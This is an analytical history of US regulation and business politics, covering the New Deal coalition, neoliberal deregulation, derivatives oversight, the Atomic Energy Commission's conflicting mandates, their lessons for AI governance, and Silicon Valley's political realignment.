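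Bankers were divided as well. The Banking Act of 1933, known as Glass-Steagall, separated ordinary banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which sell shares and bonds. Winthrop Aldrich, the head of Chase National Bank and an ally of the Rockefeller family, lobbied for the separation, which hurt the rival House of Morgan. Aldrich later blocked Morgan's attempt to have it repealed. On Ferguson's reading, this landmark regulation owed much to a fight between two groups of financiers.

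### What the donation records show

If Ferguson is right, the companies near General Electric on his chart should have given more to Roosevelt than other companies. Webber (1991), in *Business, the Democratic Party, and the New Deal*, tested this with records of contributions to the 1936 presidential campaigns and found little support. Donations from some companies all went to Republicans, while companies that gave only to Democrats were very rare, and no industry as a whole was Democratic.

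Ferguson replied that the sample was defective because it included many people who did not belong and left out others who did, notably Texas oilmen. It also missed large payments that Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric had made to the Democratic campaign. He reanalyzed Webber's data together with archival material and found that Democratic money did come from companies that were more international and more capital-intensive than the Republicans' donors.

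Both findings could be true. Suppose that a tenth of donors in steel and three-tenths of those in oil gave to Roosevelt. The industries would differ, as Ferguson found, even though neither favored the Democrats, as Webber found. But Webber and Domhoff (1996), in *Myth and Reality in Business Support for Democrats and Republicans*, cast doubt on that difference. After allowing for donors' region and religion, and for brewers' gratitude to the party that had ended Prohibition, they found no industrial sector more likely than others to support the Democrats. Most of the party's business money came from southerners, Jewish donors, heads of smaller companies, and leading businessmen in New York City.

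Public donation records also miss some of what Ferguson was trying to measure. He warned in 1984 that they often made a company look neutral when its executives clearly favoured one side, and that businessmen's most important influence came through their associates and the press, not through donations. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a letter in an archive can show that one executive helped Roosevelt without showing what his industry did. The evidence is good enough to say that some large international companies supported the New Deal, but not that they were its foundation.

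### Laws that employers did not want

Four years before Ferguson's article, the sociologist Theda Skocpol raised a different problem in *Political Response to Capitalist Crisis*. She criticised historians who saw the New Deal as a plan by far-sighted capitalists to save the system. She argued that big business did get the law it wanted in 1933, but that the law failed.

The National Industrial Recovery Act suspended antitrust rules and let each industry write a code fixing prices, output and wages. Business leaders took the idea from the First World War, when a board run largely by businessmen had organised production profitably. But that board handed out government orders during a boom. In a depression, there was less to share, and each industry tried to recover by raising prices. The economy did not recover, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935.

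The act also endorsed workers' right to organise, in a short clause, section 7(a), that employers accepted reluctantly. Even Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, had left unions out of his plan for industrial recovery. Roosevelt put Senator Wagner in charge of a board to promote the new right, but the board had to rely on persuasion, and large employers refused to cooperate. Wagner concluded that the right needed a law with penalties. According to Skocpol, virtually all large industrial employers opposed the bill he wrote. The American Liberty League, the best-known group fighting the New Deal, drew its main support from interests around DuPont and General Motors.

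Skocpol concludes that politicians and government institutions must be part of the explanation. Business had lost even its ability to veto laws that reduced its control over the workplace. Ferguson did give labour an active role, attributing the Wagner Act partly to the enormous strikes of 1934. Some of his evidence also supports Skocpol's case. When a foundation brought sympathetic businessmen and union representatives together to discuss the bill, nearly all the businessmen wanted it to restrict unfair practices by unions as well, but the unions' lawyer prevailed.

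Domhoff and Webber (2011), in *Class and Power in the New Deal*, reject Ferguson's division by industry but argue that moderate leaders of large northern companies first proposed the main farm, labour and Social Security laws. Their argument is compatible with Skocpol's account of the Wagner Act if moderates suggested a way to settle disputes and Congress then made it much stronger than they had intended.

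The capital-intensive firms may matter most for what happened afterwards, because a company that could afford a union contract had less reason to spend the next twenty years trying to destroy the Wagner Act. Tolerating a law is weaker support than funding the campaign that produced it, but it may be enough to keep the law in force.

### Eisenhower and the limits of surrender

In 1952 Republicans won the presidency and narrow majorities in both houses of Congress, which gave them a chance to repeal the New Deal. Many wanted to, but Dwight Eisenhower declined. He kept the top rate of income tax above 90 per cent, and in 1954 he signed a law extending Social Security to about ten million more people. That November he wrote to his brother Edgar that if any party tried to abolish Social Security, unemployment insurance and labour laws, "you would not hear of that party again in our political history".

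Eisenhower expanded Social Security, and in his letter he gave fear of the voters as a reason. Gerstle thinks the Cold War also mattered, because American leaders had to show workers at home and abroad that capitalism offered them a better life than communism did, and this made employers readier to share their profits. He has argued that without the Cold War, Republicans might have rolled back the New Deal in the late 1940s.

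In 1947 a Republican Congress, with the votes of many southern Democrats, passed the Taft-Hartley Act over President Harry Truman's veto. The act restricted strikes and let states ban contracts that required workers to join a union. Eisenhower therefore accepted a labour law that opponents of the unions had already weakened. The sociologist G. William Domhoff (2013) argues in *The Myth of Liberal Ascendancy* that politics turned against the New Deal as early as 1938 and that corporate dominance increased in the decades after the war. His argument is partly compatible with Gerstle's, because social insurance, high taxes and the legal right to organise survived the change of government, while business won many of the fights over how far to extend them.

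### Commissions with real powers

The New Deal also changed what federal regulators could do. In its early years, the Interstate Commerce Commission had to ask courts to enforce its orders, and it often lost. Wagner's first labour board was weaker still. Its successor, the National Labor Relations Board, could decide which workers formed a bargaining unit, hold elections among them and investigate employers who punished union members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created in 1934, could require companies to disclose their finances and stop the sale of securities when the disclosures were false. Congress also created the Federal Communications Commission that year to oversee telephones and broadcasting.

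These commissions had several members with fixed terms, usually from both parties. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Roosevelt could not dismiss William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission merely because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey was a conservative who disliked regulation, so the first person to benefit from this independence was an opponent of the New Deal.

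Antitrust enforcement grew stronger too. Glick, an economist at the University of Utah, contrasts the activist antitrust policy of the New Deal decades with the later approach of the Chicago School, whose economists and lawyers wanted courts to judge mergers mainly by their effects on prices and efficiency.

Some commissions with strong powers still failed to serve the public. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in forty years it let no new company join the major carriers. The Interstate Commerce Commission similarly protected trucking companies from competition. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote the nuclear industry as well as regulate its safety. By the 1970s, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and free-market economists agreed that some of these agencies were protecting companies at their customers' expense. Their agreement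 helped make deregulation respectable among Democrats before Ronald Reagan became president.

### The turn to the market

The New Deal coalition had begun to split before the economic crisis of the 1970s. After Democrats finally backed civil rights for Black Americans in the 1960s, many white southerners left the party, as did some of the children and grandchildren of immigrants in northern cities. The Vietnam War also divided Democrats. Then German and Japanese manufacturers, whose countries the United States had helped to rebuild, began to take markets from American firms. Factories closed, and cities lost tax revenue just as more of their residents needed help. The usual Keynesian remedies offered no good way to reduce inflation and unemployment at the same time.

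Reagan appealed to white voters who had left the Democrats and to conservative Christians, as well as to business. Gerstle calls the moral side of Reagan's coalition "neo-Victorian". In this view, people whom government left to the market would need self-discipline, and families and churches would have to teach it. This was in tension with the easy credit and wide choice of ways to live that the market offered. But it gave religious voters of modest means a reason to support a programme that cut taxes for the rich.

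Wealthy businessmen spent the 1970s preparing for such a government. Joseph Coors, a brewer, and Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to a banking fortune, funded the Heritage Foundation, and the industrialist Charles Koch supported the Cato Institute. These think tanks had policies ready when Reagan took office. He fired more than 10,000 striking air traffic controllers, and by the end of his presidency the top rate of income tax had fallen from 70 per cent to 28 per cent. Deregulation had begun under his Democratic predecessor, Jimmy Carter, with airlines and trucking.

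Gerstle emphasises donors who had always hated the New Deal. Ferguson and Joel Rogers, in their 1986 book *Right Turn*, argue that many of its old supporters changed sides. International banks and capital-intensive companies had tolerated high wages and social spending while they dominated world markets. Once foreign rivals caught up, these firms wanted lower taxes, less regulation and a larger military. Bill Farrell, reviewing the book for MERIP, which publishes on the Middle East, doubted its account of foreign policy, since presidents with the same backers had sent troops to Vietnam in the 1960s. He also found the theory too static, with little explanation of how economic change creates new political forces.

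Ferguson and Rogers cite a 1983 poll in which only 5 per cent of Americans thought regulation was too strict and 42 per cent thought it wasn't strict enough. Reagan's average approval rating in his first term was 50 per cent, below Richard Nixon's. Ferguson and Rogers think voters rejected Carter in 1980 because the economy was bad and re-elected Reagan in 1984 because it was good. On this evidence, a coalition can change the direction of policy for a generation without first persuading most people that its ideas are right, though it still has to win elections, and a growing economy helps.

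### Clinton, technology and the Telecommunications Act

Through the 1980s, Democrats in Congress resisted much of Reagan's programme, particularly his attacks on unions and welfare. Gerstle believes the Soviet collapse was the deciding factor. It opened Russia, eastern Europe and eventually much of the world to trade and investment. It also removed the rival system that had given American employers a reason to compromise with workers. Democrats had also lost three presidential elections in a row and feared they would keep losing unless they adopted more pro-market policies.

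Bill Clinton won in 1992 and signed the North American Free Trade Agreement the following year, although most House Democrats had voted against it. In 1996 he ended the federal guarantee of cash welfare for poor families. In 1999 he signed the repeal of Glass-Steagall's main barriers between banks and securities firms. Gerstle calls him "the Democratic Eisenhower" and thinks he may have done more for deregulation than Reagan.

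Clinton's surrender to the neoliberal order was incomplete. In 1993 he raised the top income tax rate to 39.6 per cent without a single Republican vote, and he spent much of the next year trying to guarantee health insurance to everyone. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, he could not have reversed Reagan's policies even if he had wanted to. But his own officials promoted free trade and financial deregulation and defended both as good Democratic policy. Lawrence Summers, his last Treasury secretary, later wrote that "any honest Democrat will admit that we are now all Friedmanites", referring to Milton Friedman.

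Technology made this change easier. Enthusiasts argued in the 1990s that computers would give buyers and sellers so much information so quickly that markets could manage risk and smooth out booms and slumps on their own. If so, many of the New Deal's rules were unnecessary. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who advised Clinton, later admitted that he and other progressives had been caught up in this enthusiasm. He wrote that Democrats had once been a check on careless deregulation but had "conceded the battle" by adopting its language.

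The Telecommunications Act of 1996 put much of this thinking into law. It was the first major revision of communications law since 1934, and it passed the House by 414 votes to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. The act let local telephone companies, long-distance carriers and cable companies enter one another's markets, and it abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own. The Federal Communications Commission remained in place and had to write detailed rules making local telephone companies open their networks to competitors. It spent years defending those rules in court.

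Internet companies got much lighter treatment. Section 230, a short part of the act, protected them from most lawsuits over what their users posted and overrode state laws that conflicted with it. Congress said it wanted the internet to remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A website could therefore grow to hundreds of millions of users without facing a publisher's legal risks or needing a broadcaster's licence. Most of the companies that later gained the most from this protection did not exist in 1996, so they could not have lobbied for it.

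Technology firms had political influence by the mid-1990s. Many Silicon Valley executives badly wanted a bill that would make it harder for shareholders to sue companies whose share price had fallen. Clinton vetoed it in December 1995, but Congress overrode the veto within days, with the help of many Democrats. The industry was becoming useful to both parties as a source of money and of optimism about growth. It had no mass membership to offer them, but it did not need one in the 1990s.

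### Brooksley Born's questions

The clearest example of how the neoliberal order treated a dissenting regulator involves derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks can use them to insure against losses, and traders to gamble. By the late 1990s, banks were arranging huge numbers of these contracts privately instead of through an exchange, and no regulator had complete information on who owed what to whom.

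Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the small independent agency that oversaw futures trading. In a May 1998 paper, the agency asked whether the private market needed more disclosure, better records or rules on how much capital dealers should hold, but it did not propose any rules. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns", and they soon asked Congress to stop Born.

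Opponents of regulation argued that if the commission suggested these contracts were futures, a court might decide that the ones traded outside an exchange were illegal, and companies could refuse to pay what they owed. Greenspan also thought regulation unnecessary because the banks and funds in this market were professionals who would watch one another's risks.

Events tested that belief within months. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund holding derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded fourteen banks and securities firms to put about $3.6 billion into the fund, because it feared for the firms on the other side of the fund's trades. The next month Congress nevertheless barred Born's commission for six months from making new rules on private derivatives. Born left the commission in 1999.

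In December 2000 Congress passed, and Clinton signed, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The act exempted most private derivatives between large investors from oversight by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and sharply limited what the Securities and Exchange Commission could do about them. It also overrode state gambling laws that might otherwise have applied. Congress created this regulatory gap deliberately, whereas it had acted within months to regulate long-distance railroad rates after the *Wabash* ruling left them without a regulator in 1886.

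Born's commission was the responsible agency, and the industry had not captured it. The commission was the one asking questions, and nobody dismissed Born for it. Banks lobbied hard against her, and Rubin had run Goldman Sachs, but Greenspan had believed in free markets long before he held office. The officials who opposed Born came from both parties and mostly shared one view of how finance worked. Formal independence let her publish a warning, but Congress and her fellow regulators did not have to act on it, and Congress could take away her agency's powers.

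The insurance company AIG later sold credit default swaps, derivatives that pay out when a borrower defaults, on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it tied to mortgages. It did not set aside enough money to cover them, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep it from failing. The report of the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis called the 2000 act "a key turning point", though the commission's Republican members dissented. Rules on derivatives might well have revealed how much of the risk had ended up at AIG, though they would not have stopped lenders from making bad mortgages.

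Ferguson gives another example in the interview *Political Investments* (Phenomenal World, 2024). Older rules had largely limited commodity futures trading to companies that produced or used the goods. After the rescue, AIG's new managers had to sell a large holding of crops, metals and other commodities. By Ferguson's account, they sold it in a single afternoon and world prices fell.

### How an order loses authority

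The crash discredited the claim that markets could manage their own risks. In October 2008 Greenspan told a congressional committee that he had found a "flaw" in his understanding of how the world worked. Levitt said he regretted opposing Born, and in 2010 Clinton said he had been wrong to follow his advisers on derivatives. That year Congress gave Born's old commission authority over most of the derivatives market she had asked about.

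Growing inequality had already weakened the neoliberal order. Gerstle told William Blair that the head of an American company earned about twenty times as much as an ordinary worker in the 1960s, and at least 200 times as much by 2000. Neoliberals had justified the gap by saying that everyone would gain from the growth it made possible. Many families kept up their spending by borrowing against their homes, which they could no longer do once house prices fell.

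Barack Obama won the presidency that November, but neoliberal ideas remained influential. Summers became his chief economic adviser. The government rescued the banks and passed a stimulus that Democrats later considered too small. Gerstle thinks even Obama's health care law followed neoliberal principles about as much as it departed from them, since most people would still buy insurance from private companies. An order can remain the source of officials and policies for years after voters stop believing in it, because nobody else has a programme ready.

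Voters' disaffection showed in falling turnout. Ferguson told Phenomenal World that turnout fell more between the 2012 presidential election and the 2014 midterms than in any comparable period except 1942, when millions of Americans were away at war. He and Walter Dean Burnham, the theorist of realignment, took this to mean that people were sick of both parties' leaders and that an upheaval was coming. In 2016 Donald Trump won the Republican nomination and the presidency while attacking free trade, and Bernie Sanders, a self-described socialist, came a strong second in the Democratic primaries. Twenty years earlier, both parties' leaders had treated those positions as beyond serious discussion. In 2018 Gerstle would not yet say that the neoliberal order had fallen. He expected it to become clear within ten years whether anyone could repair it.

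## 1946–1975: nuclear power, an industry promoted and regulated by the same agency

In the 1950s, Democrats and Republicans argued over who should build America's nuclear power stations, but few in either party doubted that the country needed them. The industry developed within the New Deal order. For about fifteen years it had public money, legal protection, and regulators who wanted it to succeed, but that arrangement collapsed over the next five years.

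### One agency and one committee

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. The commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and most of the technical information was secret. In 1952 it employed about 6,700 people, while contractors such as General Electric and the University of California employed about 135,000 more to do its work.

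The same law set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. It was the only joint committee that could write legislation, and both houses sent it every bill on atomic energy. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and by the early 1960s the committee also authorised the commission's entire budget. An American agency that loses an argument with one committee can usually look for allies on another, but Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom* that the commission had no other committee to turn to. Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, but he was free to draw his own conclusions and often criticises the commission.

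The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence. Officials supported this mainly because they feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead; the country didn't urgently need the electricity. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". The act also gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency.

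To attract investors, the commission offered free research in its laboratories and waived its fuel charges for seven years. It needed safety rules strict enough to prevent a disaster that could destroy the industry, but not so strict that they drove companies away. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might end the technology before it got started. Nobody had yet run a large commercial reactor, so the commission let a company start building before it had resolved every safety question, provided it did so before applying to operate the plant.

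### The Detroit reactor and the cap on liability

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they didn't have enough information to say it could run there safely. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor and would let the Joint Committee see it only in confidence. In August the commissioners voted three to one to allow construction. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily approve construction before they were satisfied about safety,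 but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

The Joint Committee was furious, and its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether to split the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between two agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed to make the expert committee permanent, publish its reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The commission opposed all of this, so he attached the proposals to a bill that the commission and the industry badly wanted.

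That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. A General Electric executive told Congress that without government insurance his company would stop work on a plant it was already building. The act added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million.

In the same year, one of the commission's laboratories estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The cap would have covered about 8 per cent of that damage, although Congress could vote to pay more. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission polled experts and put the odds of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. It prepared an update in 1965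 but did not publish it, because larger reactors had made the results worse. The commission released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. It gave a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths.

### Gofman and Tamplin

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and thirty-one in 1967. The commission's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its workload grew roughly sevenfold. During this boom, the commission's best-known critics came from one of its own laboratories.

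John Gofman, a physician and chemist, ran biomedical research at Livermore, a weapons laboratory that the University of California operated for the commission. He had been a student of Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the commission. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group under Gofman. In 1969 Tamplin set out to rebut the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who blamed fallout from bomb tests for a great many infant deaths. Tamplin concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect at least a hundredfold, but his own upper estimate was 8,000 fetal and 4,000 infant deaths. The commission's head of biology, John Totter, liked the rebuttal but asked Tamplin to publish his own estimates in a more technical journal instead. Tamplin refused, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his article that December.

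By then he and Gofman had turned to power stations. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average exposure of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Gofman and Tamplin started from the known harm of high doses and assumed that low doses did proportionately less. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received 0.17 rads a year, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. At first they wanted the exposure limit cut to a tenth of its level, and later to zero.

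Most radiation experts thought small doses spread over many years probably did less harm than the calculation assumed. They also saw no way the whole country could receive a dose close to the limit, since most plants in 1968 released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of that allowed in gases. One commissioner estimated that all existing and planned plants would cause less than one case a year. Gofman and Tamplin replied that the industry was about to grow enormously and that the limits should be cautious until scientists knew more.

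The commissioners considered making laboratory scientists clear their public statements in advance. Seaborg argued strongly against it, and they decided to let other scientists criticise Gofman and Tamplin instead. But Roger Batzel, a manager at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper that called for a halt to new plants. In July 1970 *The Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. The laboratory blamed budget cuts, but Gofman had lost only two of his twelve. Walker concludes that the cut to Tamplin's staff was retaliation, though he could not establish who had ordered it. He also thinks Gofman and Tamplin alarmed the public needlessly with implausible estimates and abused anyone who disagreed with them; Gofman said there was "not a shred of honesty" in any of the agency's officials.

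The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* is more sympathetic. It dates the loss of Tamplin's staff to 1972, which conflicts with the 1970 newspaper report. It adds that the commission later threatened Gofman's $250,000 for cancer research, and that he resigned after the National Cancer Institute declined to replace the money.

The commission's regulatory staff had wanted lower limits before the dispute became public. Early in 1970 the commissioners agreed to set numerical targets, but the Joint Committee made them back down. In June 1971 they defied the committee and proposed targets about a hundred times stricter than the existing limit for people living near a plant. Walker doubts they would have done so without public pressure. Gofman and Tamplin probably had the numbers wrong, but they helped bring about a change that the agency's own regulators thought was right.

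In 1969 Minnesota ordered a new nuclear plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3 per cent of the federal limit. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that only the Atomic Energy Commission could regulate radiation from reactors, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision the next year.

### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Engineers had long relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in radioactivity if that system failed. In 1966 the commission's advisers realised that a melting core might break through the building in the new, larger reactors. Public safety now depended much more on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale.

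Researchers in Idaho ran small tests in late 1970 and early 1971. They heated a simulated core nine inches long, let its water escape through a break and pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. Experts had not expected this result, which cast doubt on the methods they used to predict an accident. The tests did not prove that real systems would fail, because real reactors had twelve-foot cores and different plumbing. The commission had also been moving money from this kind of research to breeder reactors, despite complaints from its regulatory staff.

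The commission tried to keep the results secret, even from the Joint Committee, because it was under pressure to license plants faster and was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the commission's own laboratories shared its doubts.

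To settle the matter, the commission opened a public hearing in January 1972. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall took part for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which advised a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities were on the other side. A board of commission employees heard the evidence. Even so, Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, call the hearing a watershed, because outsiders had never before been able to examine in public how the commission made its safety policy.

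Some of the most damaging evidence came from the commission's own staff. According to a record since published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a staff member named Rosen said at an earlier meeting that the computer models could not predict what would happen if a large pipe broke. He did not think anyone could solve the problem within a year. The critics accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The hearing lasted 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. It damaged the commission's reputation much more than it changed the rules. The final rules, announced in December 1973, made what Walker and Wellock call small but important changes.

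### How the monopoly broke up

In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made nuclear power a leading example of a "policy monopoly", in which a small set of institutions controls a subject and a widely accepted idea justifies leaving it to them. The institutions were the commission and the Joint Committee, and the idea was that experts were turning a terrible weapon into cheap, clean energy. Such a monopoly can look permanent because people who disagree have nowhere to take their case. But if the idea loses its appeal, other committees, courts and state governments have a reason to get involved. Each gives critics another hearing, which attracts more attention, so a monopoly can collapse much faster than it formed.

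Baumgartner and Jones tracked magazine articles and congressional hearings on nuclear power over several decades. Coverage went from mostly favourable to mostly critical, while hearings became more frequent and more hostile, and spread across more committees. The change began well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The commission's worst setback came in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The commission read its new duties narrowly because it feared delays. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's "crabbed interpretation" had made "a mockery of the Act". Licensing then stopped for a long period.

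Seaborg had resigned that month. His successor, James Schlesinger, did not appeal, and in October he told industry leaders not to expect the commission to fight their political and commercial battles. The new Environmental Protection Agency had already taken over radiation standards for the general public. Other congressional committees claimed some jurisdiction over nuclear power, and in the spring of 1975 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs heard four days of testimony, published in *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975).

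The commission's critics wanted to separate promotion from regulation. Nixon also wanted a separate agency, because he hoped it would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Congress agreed to the split in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975, and a new research agency took over the development of nuclear power. The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977.

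The coalition lost control of oversight while many Americans still supported nuclear power. Support fell during the 1970s, but in one survey, opponents of building more plants did not outnumber supporters until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, four years after the agency was split.

### Did regulation then become too strict?

The industry complained about regulation long before the split. By 1970 the average review of a construction application took more than eighteen months, up from about a year in 1965, and one utility executive called the process a "modern day Spanish Inquisition". After Three Mile Island, the new regulator stopped issuing operating licences for months and tightened its rules on training, equipment and evacuation. Yet the containment building had held, and careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

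Critics of the stricter rules argue that delays and repeated changes made plants much more expensive, so utilities burned more coal, which also kills people. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the regulator and calls for targeted changes. President Donald Trump went further in May 2025, ordering a wholesale revision of the regulator's rules to be finished within eighteen months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

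It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to the industry's decline, because demand for electricity also slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose. The industry caused some of the delay itself by selling reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated one much larger than 200, since each new design raised questions that regulators had to answer.

There were also good reasons to look harder at safety. In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major accident, and its leaders expected him to reassure the public. His 1974 draft found that the consequences would usually be limited, but it put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the customary estimate of one in a million. It traced most of the risk to small leaks and human error. Both contributed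 to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators turned down the emergency cooling. Regulation may well have been too lax about some dangers in the 1960s and too slow in the 1980s.

### What carries over to AI

Some of the same conditions exist in AI. Politicians of both parties fear falling behind a foreign rival, which makes any delay for safety look dangerous. The US government also placed its first AI testing institute in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Officials there could favour the industry without being corrupt. The atomic energy commissioners took safety seriously, but they found it easier to assume that engineers would solve a safety problem than that companies would keep investing.

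The government has much less control over AI than it had over nuclear power. In 1954 it owned the fuel and most of the knowledge, and no company could run a reactor without its permission. AI developers built their systems largely with private money and can release most of them without a federal licence. They can also keep test results secret as business information, without security classification. An AI researcher in Tamplin's position would probably work for a company, and a senator like Muskie, who gave Gofman and Tamplin a hearing, would have less power to demand an explanation from that company than from a federal agency.

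Leading AI developers are few, as reactor manufacturers were, but some release models that anyone can download and modify, so licensing the developers would not cover everyone who used those models. Harm from AI may also be harder to trace than a reactor accident, which happens at a known place and releases radioactive material that instruments can measure. About 144,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island, and nobody could have hidden that. Harm from AI may be scattered among many users, or look like an ordinary fraud or software fault, so outsiders may not find out what caused it.

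The AI coalition has no equivalent of the Joint Committee. Several congressional committees and dozens of state legislatures deal with AI, so its critics have many more places to make their case than opponents of nuclear power had in 1960. Federal preemption could block state regulation, as it blocked Minnesota's in 1971.

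## 2016–2025: how the technology industry changed sides and brought an AI agenda into government

In 2011 President Barack Obama asked how government could help Silicon Valley, and nearly all of its leaders seemed to support the Democrats, according to the Ash Center's *How did the Democrats Lose Silicon Valley?*. In 2016 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, stood out among them by openly endorsing Donald Trump. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Hillary Clinton the "obvious choice", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called Trump "unfit to be President". In January 2025 the heads of Meta, Google and Apple joined Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk in the Capitol Rotunda to watch Trump take office again.

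### Critics in both parties

The industry's trouble in Washington began before Joe Biden became president. Facebook disclosed in 2017 that Russian operatives had used it to try to influence American voters, and in 2018 that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, might have obtained data on 87 million users. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a good effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019. Politicians in both parties attacked the companies, though for different reasons. In Middlebury's *With Gary Winslett*, the political scientist says left-wing populists mostly complain about monopoly, and right-wing populists about limits on free speech. Trump's Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook that December.

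Views on antitrust in the technology industry cut across party lines. Biden appointed Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for her criticism of Amazon, to lead the Federal Trade Commission. Thomas Ferguson told Phenomenal World that her appointment reflected the influence of Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. He said a strong minority in Silicon Valley also believes the big platforms bleed smaller start-ups, as does J. D. Vance's wing of the Republican Party. Some of Khan's opponents were Democrats, including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and wanted Harris to get rid of Khan.

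Gary Gensler, Biden's chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, sued the crypto exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023 for selling what he considered unregistered securities. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, whose firm had invested billions of dollars in crypto, announced in July 2024 that they would back Trump. They objected to Biden's approach to crypto and AI, and to a proposed tax on investment gains that wealthy people had not yet cashed in. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump* thought they were also "quite hurt" that senior officials had not been keener to talk to them.

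Many liberals think Biden drove the technology industry away. In *Gilded Rage*, the economist Paul Krugman interviews the journalist Jacob Silverman about his book of the same name. Silverman argues that technology companies did fine under Biden and that their turn to the right had begun much earlier. *How liberals lost tech* (McGillis, 2026) accepts that Biden drove away Andreessen and Horowitz, but not Thiel, who has long been hostile to established institutions and regards the large technology companies as part of the problem. For people like Thiel, McGillis writes, populism is "the whole point". A Democratic president who dropped the antitrust cases might win back some people like Andreessen and Horowitz, but would have little to offer people like Thiel.

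### One donor and everyone else

Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, within about an hour of an assassination attempt on Trump. By the end of the campaign, Musk was by far the industry's largest donor. In *Robo-Trump*, Claypool (2025) counted $764.5 million in political spending by technology executives and investors during the 2024 election cycle and most of 2025. Musk gave $351 million of it, or 46 per cent. Claypool works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation of the industry, and his total includes some money donors had pledged but not yet paid.

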